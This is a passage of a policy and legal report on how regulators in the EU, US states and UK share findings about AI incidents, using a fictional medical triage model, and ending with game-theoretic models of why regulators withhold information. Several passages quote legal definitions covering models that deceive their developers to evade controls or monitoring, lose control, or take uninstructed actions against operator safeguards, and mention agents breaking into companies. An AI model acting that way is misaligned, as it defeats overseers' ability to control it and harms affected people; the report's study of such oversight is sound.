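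The Commission has published a separate template for these reports, and act legal notes the Commission's assurance that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. A developer that fears incriminating itself will put as little as possible in writing, which leaves regulators with less to share.

The safety chapter of the voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice gives signatories two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code and committed to reassessing risks after serious incidents. But the code has only "limited legal effect", according to a recital of the 2026 amendment, and signing it does not create a presumption that the developer complies with the Act.

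Some incidents will also reach authorities under cybersecurity law. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. A break-in that exploits a flaw in an AI product could therefore lead to separate reports under the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act.

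### Requests to the AI Office

A national market surveillance authority may be unable to conclude its investigation of a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the general-purpose model inside it. Article 75(3), as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75 AI Act*, lets the authority send the AI Office a reasoned request for that information. The Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days, and can force the developer to hand it over. The authority must keep the information confidential.

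This is the Act's clearest duty to answer another authority, but it applies only if the national authority is already investigating and has made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself. The AI Office decides which information is relevant, and an authority that doesn't suspect the model has no reason to request it.

Article 75(2) covers general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for a high-risk purpose. If market surveillance authorities have sufficient reason to think such a system breaks the rules, they must evaluate it together with the AI Office. They must also inform the other market surveillance authorities and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states are represented.

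The amendment made the AI Office solely responsible for two kinds of AI systems. The first is systems whose maker, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. The second is AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some systems of the first kind, including regulated products such as medical devices, and AI that banks provide as part of their financial services. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, the new arrangement starts on 2 August 2026.

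Providers of high-risk systems in either group report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the market surveillance authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is located, which may not be the country where the harm occurred. If a chatbot harms someone in Portugal and the provider's legal representative is in Ireland, this rule requires the Office to inform the Irish authority but not the Portuguese one.

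A national authority that suspects that one of these systems violates the Act can ask the Office to step in. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will. If it does, it must keep the country's contact point informed of major developments, but "without disclosing any confidential information", so the authority that made the request may learn the outcome without seeing the evidence.

The Office has a broader duty to share information when it brings in outside experts or auditors to help monitor these systems. Article 75a(7) requires it to pass the information obtained to the relevant national authorities. The next paragraph restricts the use of all information collected under the article to the purposes of the AI Act. On that wording, a medical device regulator could use the information to enforce the AI Act but not as evidence in a case under medical device law.

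Another limit on using information applies within the Commission, which enforces both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The European Union's legislators state in a recital that officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Recitals are not binding as articles are, but judges rely on them to interpret the law. A company under investigation for its chatbot could therefore refuse to let the Commission use its answers in a case about its platform.

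Under Article 75d, a company facing a decision by the AI Office may see the Office's file, but not its correspondence with national authorities, their internal documents or confidential information. National officials can therefore write candidly, although the Office may still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. The practical rules are not yet settled, and the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) responds to a draft of them.

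### Rights bodies, financial supervisors and other countries

Article 77 is the Act's broadest provision for sharing information between regulators with different mandates. It applies to national bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. These bodies may request any information or documentation that a market surveillance authority holds under the Act, if they need it for their own work. The market surveillance authority must grant access without undue delay, and where necessary it must first get the material from the provider or deployer.

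The amendment widened this gateway by removing its limit to the high-risk uses in Annex III. It also added a duty of mutual assistance, which includes exchanging information where either side needs it to enforce its own law. A market surveillance authority could rely on this to warn a data protection authority that had not requested information. But a banking supervisor or a medical regulator would have trouble using Article 77, since neither exists mainly to protect fundamental rights.

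Article 74 gives some sector regulators the job of market surveillance for high-risk AI. The authority that oversees medical devices normally also oversees high-risk AI in them, and the financial supervisor normally does so for high-risk AI that financial institutions use in providing their services. Information then doesn't have to pass between authorities. A member state may choose another authority if it ensures coordination. Authorities that do this work for certain banks must also report to the European Central Bank any information that might be relevant to its supervisory work. For sharing between sectors, the article only requires member states to "facilitate coordination" between market surveillance authorities and other relevant regulators.

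Article 79 requires market surveillance authorities to share information about risky AI systems across borders, but only after one authority has completed an evaluation. An authority must evaluate whether a system complies with the Act if it has sufficient reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system does not comply and the problem extends beyond the country, the authority must tell the Commission and the other member states what it found and what action it has demanded. If the company fails to act and the authority restricts the product, the other member states must report any measures of their own and any further information they have.

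### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 sets the confidentiality rules for all these exchanges, and the amendment left it unchanged. It binds the Commission, market surveillance authorities, the private bodies that certify products, and anyone else "involved in the application of this Regulation". According to *Article 78*, they must handle information so as to protect, in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code, except where EU trade secrets law permits disclosure, for instance to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest;
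- the effective application of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

The words "in particular" leave room for other interests. Like the MiFID rules, Article 78 does not define "confidential", so a court might apply the test of likely harm from *Baumeister*. However, Article 78 has no equivalent of MiFID's general ban on disclosure. Paragraph 4 states that the rules on confidentiality do not affect authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings. This preserves gateways in other laws but creates none, so an official who wants to share a finding still needs a provision that allows it.

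Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess risk and exercise their powers, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. This reduces the damage from a leak but makes patterns harder to find, because an authority that closed a case last year may have deleted the details that would connect it to a new one.

The rule on onward disclosure in Article 78 is ambiguously drafted. Before disclosing information that national authorities exchanged in confidence with each other or with the Commission, the recipient must consult the authority that supplied it and the deployer "when" police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use certain high-risk systems and disclosure would endanger public and national security. The condition may apply to the whole rule, which would then cover only these sensitive cases, or it may apply only to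 the deployer, in which case the recipient must always consult the supplying authority. Either way, consultation is weaker than originator consent, because the supplying authority can object but has no veto under Article 78.

The exchange also may not include sensitive data about the operations of police and migration authorities. When such an authority is the provider of a biometric, policing or migration system, the technical documentation must stay on its premises. The market surveillance authority can see it immediately or obtain a copy on request, but only staff with the right security clearance may do so. A flaw in a model that the police use may therefore be the hardest to compare with the same flaw elsewhere.

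The Commission and member states may share confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" if they have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. The British safety institute and CAISI are not regulators, so on a strict reading the Commission could not use this provision to send either of them a confidential file, though it might share one with a British or American financial regulator.

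### Where the fictional finding can go

At first, only the institute and the developer know that the model drops its warnings in long conversations. The Act does not require a safety institute to report such a finding unless its country has made it one of the authorities that enforce the Act. National law and the testing agreement determine whether the official may tell anyone. If both allow it, she could write to the AI Office or complain to a market surveillance authority. Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act may make such a complaint.

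The developer must report serious incidents to the AI Office if its model has systemic risk. But it knows only about a test in which nobody was hurt, not about the two patients who arrived late, so the finding will go no further unless the developer chooses to report it.

Article 26 will require the hospital, as a deployer, to tell the provider and the market surveillance authority when it identifies a serious incident, but this is one of the postponed rules. For now, someone at the hospital must first suspect the tool, and the usual reporting route is then medical device law, which requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to the device regulator.

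Suppose a doctor does, and the maker files a report. The device regulator tests the tool in short conversations and finds nothing wrong. It asks the developer about the model, but the developer declines to answer. Today the regulator can ask the Commission to use the Commission's powers over the model, but no deadline applies. Once the high-risk rules cover the tool, the regulator can invoke Article 75(3). The AI Office could then make the developer hand over the institute's result, and would have to send the regulator whatever is relevant within 30 days.

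That way, the finding reaches the regulator through a legal duty to report, and the institute keeps its promise of confidentiality. The developer may see little difference from a broken promise, because it agreed to a confidential test and the result still reached an authority that can take the product off the market. Keeping the institute out of enforcement therefore protects the developer less than either might assume.

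If the regulator concludes that the triage tool breaks the Act and is on sale abroad, Article 79 requires it to inform the Commission and the other member states. But the notice would be about that tool, so authorities that oversee other products built on the same model might see no reason to read it.

The banking supervisor is in the weakest position. The financial uses in Annex III are credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, so the bank's investment adviser is probably not high-risk. Losses on funds are not a danger to health or safety, so Article 79 is also hard to apply. The Act does not require the device regulator to tell the banking supervisor about the model. Article 78 would not prevent it from doing so if national law permitted the disclosure, but without such a provision the finding stays within the health sector.

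Under the Act, evidence of discrimination can pass between regulators with different mandates more easily than evidence of physical danger. If the model instead dropped its warnings sooner for users who wrote in broken German, the maker might have to report discrimination under Article 73 once the high-risk rules applied, even though the tool is a medical device. The market surveillance authority would then have to inform the equality body, which could use Article 77 to see the file.

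### Are the Act's powers enough?

Critics object first to the threshold for reporting. Fischer and Presta note that the definition of a serious incident arguably excludes the Hugging Face break-in, because it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think that OpenAI had to report the break-in, but that the duty may not cover similar incidents in future. This is a serious weakness for sharing, because authorities can only pass on the reports they receive.

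It is also unclear how far the Act covers models still in testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built on concepts such as "placing on the market", and that experts disagree on how the AI Office's powers apply before release. The Commission replies that developers must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that models never released to the public may fall under the Act.

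Those who think the Act is strong enough point to the AI Office's existing powers. A Commission spokesperson said in September 2026 that the EU has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office can obtain access to models, run its own evaluations, require fixes and restrict or recall dangerous models. He thinks the Office has enough legal power but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. The amendment requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure.

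Legal powers do not guarantee that the Office gets accurate information. The Future Society and other groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they ask the EU to build the capacity to check. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin says a developer can also avoid enforcement by announcing that it has fixed the problem or switched to a different model.

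Benifei's argument is convincing on the relationship between the AI Office and developers, but it doesn't answer the complaint about routes between regulators, because every power he lists is over companies. The Office could obtain a complete account of the fictional defect and still have no duty to tell the banking supervisor. Closing that gap might not require another amendment to the Act. Article 78 leaves other legal gateways for sharing information intact, so a national parliament could let its AI, medical and financial authorities exchange such findings, much as Germany has done for its competition and data protection authorities.

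## Rules and agreements in the United States, the United Kingdom and between AI safety institutes

Three American states have enacted laws on advanced AI that allow reports to be shared. California enacted Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). In March 2026, New York's governor signed the amendments that gave the state's RAISE Act its present form (MLex, *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

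All three laws cover "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard, because these companies operate in all three states.

### What a developer must report

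A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident", a term that the three laws define identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. It means any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury;
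- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about;
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

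Ordinary product failures fall outside this definition. In the fictional case, the two patients who arrived late may have been seriously harmed, but nobody stole the model's weights or lost control of it, and it did not deceive its developer. The developer would have nothing to report in any of the three states. According to Fischer and Presta, even the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside companies have not clearly met the definition.

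Arnold and Llerena object that the definition makes a developer decide whether its model practised deception, or whether catastrophic risk has risen, before it has to report, when officials need the report to work that out. They would widen the duty, and they think the extra burden would be acceptable because the reports are so short. A developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. It need not say which safeguards were on or how it discovered the problem. It also need not list the products built on the model, the information a medical or banking regulator would most need.

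Members of the public can also report incidents in all three states, so a doctor at the hospital could report one. The agencies must review developers' reports but only "may" review hers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York should collect reports from the whole supply chain, partly because the developer of an openly downloadable model often can't see what happens to it. They also argue that a threshold based on computing power misses the risks of AI agents, because those risks depend on an agent's autonomy, the tools it can use and where people deploy it.

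### Where the states may send the reports

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | Same as New York |
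| Who else may get incident reports | Legislature, governor, federal government, "appropriate state agencies" | "Other governmental entities" | Same as California |
| Who else may get summaries of risk from developers' own use of their models | Nobody named | "Other governmental entities" | Nobody named |
| If a developer reports under a federal standard instead | No copy to the state required | Copy to the state at the same time | No copy to the state required |

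All three clauses allow information sharing but do not require it, so no state agency has to tell a medical regulator anything. The only rule that could send a report directly to another authority applies to the developer, which must tell an "appropriate" authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. That authority could be a sector regulator, but the laws mention only law enforcement and public safety agencies as examples.

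California and Illinois set stricter cautions on sharing reports than New York does. Under the Californian provision, which Counsel Stack reprints, officials who pass on a report "shall strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has almost the same wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists reasons to share, such as the severity of the incident and the need to coordinate with other agencies, and says only that the office "may" consider trade secrets and the other risks. The office must also consider sending reports to the state's Attorney General, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

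None of these clauses limits how the information can be used or requires the originator's consent. Unless another law prevents it, an enforcer could therefore receive a developer's report and use it against the developer. The risk to the developer may be small because the reports are so short.

The clauses also differ on sharing between states. California's "appropriate state agencies" most naturally means its own agencies, so it has no clear permission to warn New York. New York's "other governmental entities" is broad enough to include California's emergency office, and perhaps a foreign authority. A developer will often have to report the same incident to all three states, but California may receive its report 12 days after the others, and New York could have shared its copy with California by then.

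All three laws exempt incident reports from their state's public records law, but only New York's expressly keeps that exemption after the office sends a report to another governmental body. A federal agency that received a report would apply the federal public records law, which has its own exemption for trade secrets.

The most important restriction applies to information about developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use, by default every three months. These summaries may be the state's only information about unreleased models. California and Illinois tell their agencies to limit access to "personnel with a specific need to know". Their sharing clauses name outside recipients for incident reports but not for the summaries, which suggests that legislators meant the summaries to stay within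 the agencies, though a lenient reading of "need to know" might include a federal official.

Arnold and Llerena find this restriction confusing. They argue that most of the work of producing information is done once a developer has written it down, and that the federal government is better placed than a state to act on a threat to national security. There is a case for the restriction, because a summary may describe an unreleased model of interest to competitors and foreign spies, and each extra copy increases the risk of a leak. New York's law suggests that a state can protect the summaries and still share them, since it limits access within the office to authorised staff but lets the office pass the summaries on.

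From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and these audits will produce further findings. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to maintain confidentiality and may redact the report before the state receives it.

The choice of agency also affects sharing. New York's office answers to the superintendent of financial services, who also supervises banks and insurers in the state. If a bank's AI adviser had a reportable defect, the office could warn the bank's supervisors without sending the information outside the department. California and Illinois chose emergency management agencies, which are used to working with many other agencies in a disaster but do not license banks or medical devices.

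### When a federal standard takes over

A developer may eventually be able to satisfy the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois by following a federal standard. California and New York allow their agencies to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents with equivalent or stricter reporting requirements. Illinois instructs its agency to do so, but the federal standard must also require independent audits. A federal standard can qualify in any of the three states even if it doesn't require developers to report to the state.

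New York requires developers to send it a copy of any report they make to federal authorities. California and Illinois have no such rule, so they could lose the reports their own laws require and have to rely on the federal government to share them. Because a guidance document can qualify, even a voluntary federal practice might replace state reporting if its reporting standards were strict enough. A developer that chose to follow that practice and then failed to do so would be breaking state law.

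### The federal side in late 2026

Fischer and Presta write that no federal law clearly requires companies to report that a model has broken out of its limits. The government relies on companies' promises instead. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released in September 2026, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits.

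CAISI's access to models depends on voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute, and gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Trade Secrets Act binds CAISI's staff, so an official would need the developer's consent or other legal authority to send the developer's trade secrets to the Food and Drug Administration. Agencies whose experts join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce don't have to wait for CAISI to refer information to them.

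The White House task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, wants a government-wide channel through which developers would tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents. At its first formal meeting, in October 2026, it assigned the design to Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, according to Hoefer. His design will determine whether any of these reports go on to banking or medical regulators.

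A day after that meeting, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The agencies define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The AI system is the source of the incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. The definition excludes cases in which an attacker mainly directed the agent, for instance by planting instructions in a web page it reads.

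The practices also cover near misses that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Companies should preserve the evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause and write a report before restarting the system. They can send information about incidents and near misses to all three agencies.

The federal threshold for reporting is much lower than that of the states, which require reports on events so extreme that a developer may never have one. Federal agencies invite voluntary reports on more common events that they would learn from. Hoefer adds that a candid report could also help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. Guidance alone cannot stop a court from ordering a company to produce such a report, so a cautious lawyer may advise sending as little as possible.

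The fictional defect fits none of these channels well. A model that forgets its safety warnings in a long conversation has not overridden its operator's controls in the sense the agencies mean, and the triage tool is a finished product, not an agent in training. The Food and Drug Administration would probably have to learn of the late arrivals through its own system for reporting device problems, which would not include CAISI's findings.

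### What Britain's institute can tell regulators

The United Kingdom has no general requirement for AI developers to report incidents, so it depends much more on what its AI Security Institute finds. The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combined evaluations of more than 30 advanced systems, according to Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. The institute tests systems by agreement with developers and leaves regulation to other bodies.

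The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statute of its own, so no law lists the regulators it may inform or restricts its disclosures in the way that section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act restricts those of the Financial Conduct Authority. A British government department can usually share information for its ordinary work without specific statutory permission. It must still comply with its contracts, data protection law and the common-law duty of confidence, which protects information given on the understanding that it will stay private.

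In practice, what the institute can pass on depends largely on the testing agreement. If the agreement allows the institute to share results with regulators, it can write to the financial, medical or data protection regulator. Data protection law will seldom prevent this, because test results rarely contain personal data. If the agreement requires the institute to keep results confidential, the official could invoke the rule that a strong public interest can justify breaking a confidence. A danger to patients might well qualify, but she would have to make that judgement herself, knowing that the developer could refuse to let the institute test its next model.

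Sharing information in the other direction is harder. The Financial Conduct Authority may know which banks use a model and what their customers have complained about, but it needs a gateway in the Treasury's regulations before it can tell the institute anything confidential. The same restriction applies to the institute's own finding once the authority has received it for its functions under the Act. The authority could act on the finding in its own field, but would need a gateway or the necessary consents to send it to the medical regulator.

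The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and the communications regulator Ofcom. They use it to plan joint work, study new technology and explain to companies how their rules fit together. The forum is voluntary, and membership gives them no legal power to share confidential information. Each regulator is bound by its own secrecy statute: the Enterprise Act 2002, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Data Protection Act 2018 and the Communications Act 2003. Members can freely discuss how chatbots tend to fail, but two of them can exchange a file on a named company only if a legal provision covers that particular disclosure. The regulator of medicines and medical devices and the AI Security Institute aren't members, so the forum would be missing two of the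 bodies that matter most in the fictional case.

### The network of institutes

The institutes also work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members included Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and the European Union. In their mission statement, which is not a treaty, they agreed to cooperate on research, testing methods and the interpretation of results, and to share information and tools with countries that have less capacity. They did not promise to give each other confidential findings.

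In the first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, so they needed no developer's permission to compare results. A later exercise on AI agents, in July 2025, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The participants were more interested in how to run such tests than in how particular models scored. In February 2026 the network published points of consensus on automated evaluations. Members have therefore shared test questions, methods and results on openly available models. Warnings about unreleased models have to go through closer relationships, such as the one between the British institute and CAISI.

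Shared testing methods still help an authority that later receives a finding. Qiao and colleagues note that one model can yield different conclusions under different benchmarks and risk categories. A regulator that is familiar with the test can judge a result from abroad without repeating it.

The European Union's place in the network is awkward because it takes part through the AI Office, which can fine developers. An institute that shares a confidential finding with the network is therefore sharing it with an enforcer. The AI Office may be unable to share information in return. Arnold and Llerena hope that Article 78(5) of the AI Act will let it send useful information to the United States, but CAISI probably doesn't qualify to receive it because it isn't a regulator. The new office in New York's financial regulator may have a better claim to a European file than CAISI, the federal body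 that tests the models.

### How many countries have arrangements to refer incidents

The closest thing to a count is an assessment of 24 countries by Qiao and colleagues, which a programme of the World Internet Conference published in November 2026. It covers each country as of 31 August 2026, using 130 yes-or-no questions grouped under 22 indicators. One indicator, on incident reporting and the sharing of near misses, has six questions. The first four are whether the country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents, whether it has a legal duty to report them, whether reporting covers near misses, and whether there are formal arrangements to refer incident information between institutions or notify the public. The other two are whether official records show that an authority has handled a specific incident since 2024, and whether officials have responded to any of the country's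 incidents in public databases.

Qiao and colleagues use the answers to place each country in one of five tiers. They check the conditions from the top tier down and assign the highest tier that fits, rather than adding up points.

| Tier | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | A channel, a duty, a referral or notification arrangement and records of handling, plus either coverage of near misses or a response to an incident in a database |
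| A | A channel, a duty and records of handling |
| B | A channel, a duty or a referral or notification arrangement; or else both records of handling and a response to an incident in a database |
| C | Records of handling, or a response to an incident in a database |
| D | None of these |

Around a quarter of the countries, or about six, reached tier S or A, which Qiao and colleagues call "relatively stable arrangements". The number of countries in which one authority has a formal route to another could be higher or lower than six. A country can reach tier A without formal arrangements for referral, while one with a good referral system can be in tier B because it has no reporting duty. A country can also meet the referral criterion merely by notifying the public, and Qiao and colleagues present results only for whole indicators, so the answers on referral can't be separated out.

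On neighbouring indicators, more than half of the countries have relatively stable arrangements for coordination between agencies, but fewer than 30% have them for sharing risk information across borders. The second figure is hard to interpret because tier A requires a country to have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario. Two governments that exchange warnings every week but have never joined such an exercise would each get a B.

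Some of the counting rules favor particular countries. France, Germany and Italy get credit for directly applicable EU regulations. The assessment can also count state laws, so California's reporting duty may raise the American score even though it binds only a few developers. Other countries may score too low because Qiao and colleagues used public information and recorded a "no" wherever they found no evidence. That is a reasonable way to check for laws, but agencies often don't publish their agreements with one another, and this method would miss those.

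## Formal models of why regulators withhold information

Many laws let an authority share a confidential finding without requiring it to. Economists have studied how authorities use that freedom, mostly for banks that operate in several countries. Their models assume that an authority cares about its own mandate and gives other mandates little or no weight. On that assumption, an authority can have sound reasons to withhold a finding even when the law allows it to share.

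### Home and host supervisors of a failing bank

A bank with operations abroad has a home supervisor, which oversees the group from the country of its head office, and host supervisors, which oversee its branches or subsidiaries elsewhere. These supervisors exchange information under memoranda of understanding and in supervisory colleges, which are standing groups of one bank's supervisors. The memoranda are not binding, so a supervisor can ignore one without penalty, as Beck (2016) notes in *Regulatory Cooperation on Cross-Border Banking*.

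*Cross border banking supervision* (D'Hulster, 2011) examines how national supervisors' incentives change as a bank weakens. It finds that cooperation breaks down unless their countries have agreed beforehand how to wind up the bank and who will bear the losses.

Ahmad Fontán, Beck and colleagues (2019), including D'Hulster, argue in the World Bank paper *Banking Supervision and Resolution in the EU* that a supervisor's incentive to withhold or distort information depends on whether the parent bank or its subsidiary is in trouble. If the parent is in trouble, the home supervisor has a strong incentive to delay and to tell the host as little as possible, because a host that knew the truth would "ring-fence" the subsidiary, stopping money from flowing to a parent that may badly need it. If the subsidiary is in trouble, the home supervisor may be keen to share what it knows, while the host has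 reason to exaggerate the problem so that the parent sends capital.

The supervisors may also disagree about how much the problem matters. In some small countries of central and eastern Europe, a subsidiary can be vital to the local economy but trivial to its parent, so the home supervisor gives it low priority. Different mandates add to the disagreement. In a 2004 speech, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand pointed out that some supervisors exist mainly to protect depositors, while its own goal was a sound and efficient financial system. It expected such differences to matter most when a bank was in distress. Beck similarly argues that the value of a memorandum rises and falls with the bank's share price.

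In the 2012 version of her paper, D'Hulster concludes that better cooperation is not enough unless supervisors have the right incentives at every stage. Her argument applies only partly to AI. When a bank fails, supervisors in different countries compete for its limited assets, whereas a warning about an AI model is not used up when a second authority receives it. AI authorities therefore have less reason to compete, though they may still do so to avoid blame or to keep a developer's cooperation.

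### A game about closing a bank

Holthausen and Rønde (2005), in *Cooperation in International Banking Supervision*, turned the conflict into a formal game. The players are a multinational bank, its home supervisor and a host supervisor. Each supervisor counts only the welfare of its own country. The game has four steps:

1. The bank decides how to divide its investments between the countries.
2. The host supervisor learns the condition of the branch in its country.
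3. The host supervisor reports to the home supervisor. The report costs nothing to send, and the home supervisor cannot verify it. Economists call this "cheap talk".
4. The home supervisor decides whether to close the bank.

The host supervisor reveals only as much as serves its own country's interests. If closure would hurt the host country more than the home country, the host supervisor has a reason to describe a weak branch as healthy. The home supervisor knows this and gives less weight to favorable reports. As a result, it closes some banks that should stay open and leaves open others that should close.

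The outcome improves as the two countries' interests converge, but an earlier version of the paper shows that supervisors can reach the best closure rule only if those interests match perfectly. The bank can also exploit the disagreement by placing its investments where they make closure less likely.

Perhaps the most surprising result is that giving the decision to a supranational supervisor with no information of its own can improve outcomes, especially when national interests are far apart. This is probably because the national supervisors were telling each other little anyway, and the supranational supervisor at least counts the losses in both countries.

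Later models qualify the case for a single authority. In Colliard's *Monitoring the Supervisors* (2013), local supervisors ignore harm abroad but can inspect a bank at lower cost than a central supervisor, so the best arrangement depends partly on how severe that harm is. Segura and Zeng (2026) studied a single authority that runs a common deposit insurance fund. This authority has no reason to ring-fence, but banks may respond by integrating too much across borders. Welfare can then fall when underlying risk in the economy is low.

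### How much a biased sender can say

The theory of cheap talk goes back to Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver takes an action that affects both. They proved that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies.

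Suppose a medical regulator has evidence about the risk from an AI model, and a market surveillance authority must decide how strictly to restrict the model. The risk is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The authority wants the strictness to equal the risk. The medical regulator is more cautious and wants the strictness to exceed the risk by *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the strictness chosen and the strictness it wanted.

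Let *b* be 0.1. If the authority believed any number it heard, the regulator would report a risk of 0.3 as 0.4. The authority would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the regulator would have to report 0.5, and so on. The authority therefore cannot assume that any exact number is the regulator's true estimate.

It can, however, believe a statement that the risk is below or above some boundary *t*. If it hears "below *t*", its best action is the middle of that range, *t*/2. If it hears "above *t*", its best action is (1 + *t*)/2. A regulator that finds a risk of exactly *t* must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise it would also misreport risks slightly to one side of the boundary. It wants an action of *t* + 0.1, which must therefore lie halfway between the two actions:

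*t* + 0.1 = (1 + 2*t*)/4, so *t* = 0.3.

The authority responds to a report of "below 0.3" with an action of 0.15 and to "above 0.3" with an action of 0.65. A regulator that finds a risk of 0.2 wants an action of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully reports "below 0.3".

The general formula for the boundary is *t* = 0.5 − 2*b*. When *b* reaches 0.25, the boundary falls to zero and the lower range disappears. The regulator would then raise the alarm whatever it had found, and the authority would learn nothing from the alarm. With a smaller *b*, there may be room for more than two ranges. Each must be wider than the one below it by 4*b*, according to *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024). With *b* at 0.1, a third range would not fit, because even if the lowest had no width, the other two would need 0.4 and 0.8.

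| Difference in preferences (*b*) | Messages the receiver can believe | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact risk | 0 |
| 0.05 | "Below 0.13", "0.13 to 0.47", "above 0.47" | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | "Below 0.3", "above 0.3" | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | "Below 0.1", "above 0.1" | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | None | 0.083 |

The sender is worse off too. Its average loss is the receiver's average loss plus *b* squared, so when *b* is 0.1 it loses 0.041, compared with 0.01 if it could commit in advance to telling the whole truth. An authority with a known bias therefore has a selfish reason to accept rules that make its reports reliable.

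A safety institute that wants to protect its relationship with a developer has the opposite bias. If it prefers an action 0.1 milder than the receiver does, the boundary between its two messages moves to 0.7. The receiver can believe an alarm, because the institute would rather not raise one. But the institute sends the same message for a risk of 0.6 as for a risk of 0.1, and the receiver responds to both with an action of 0.35. Moderately serious findings, such as a model that drops its warnings only in long conversations, are the most likely to get too weak a response.

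### Messages that the receiver can check

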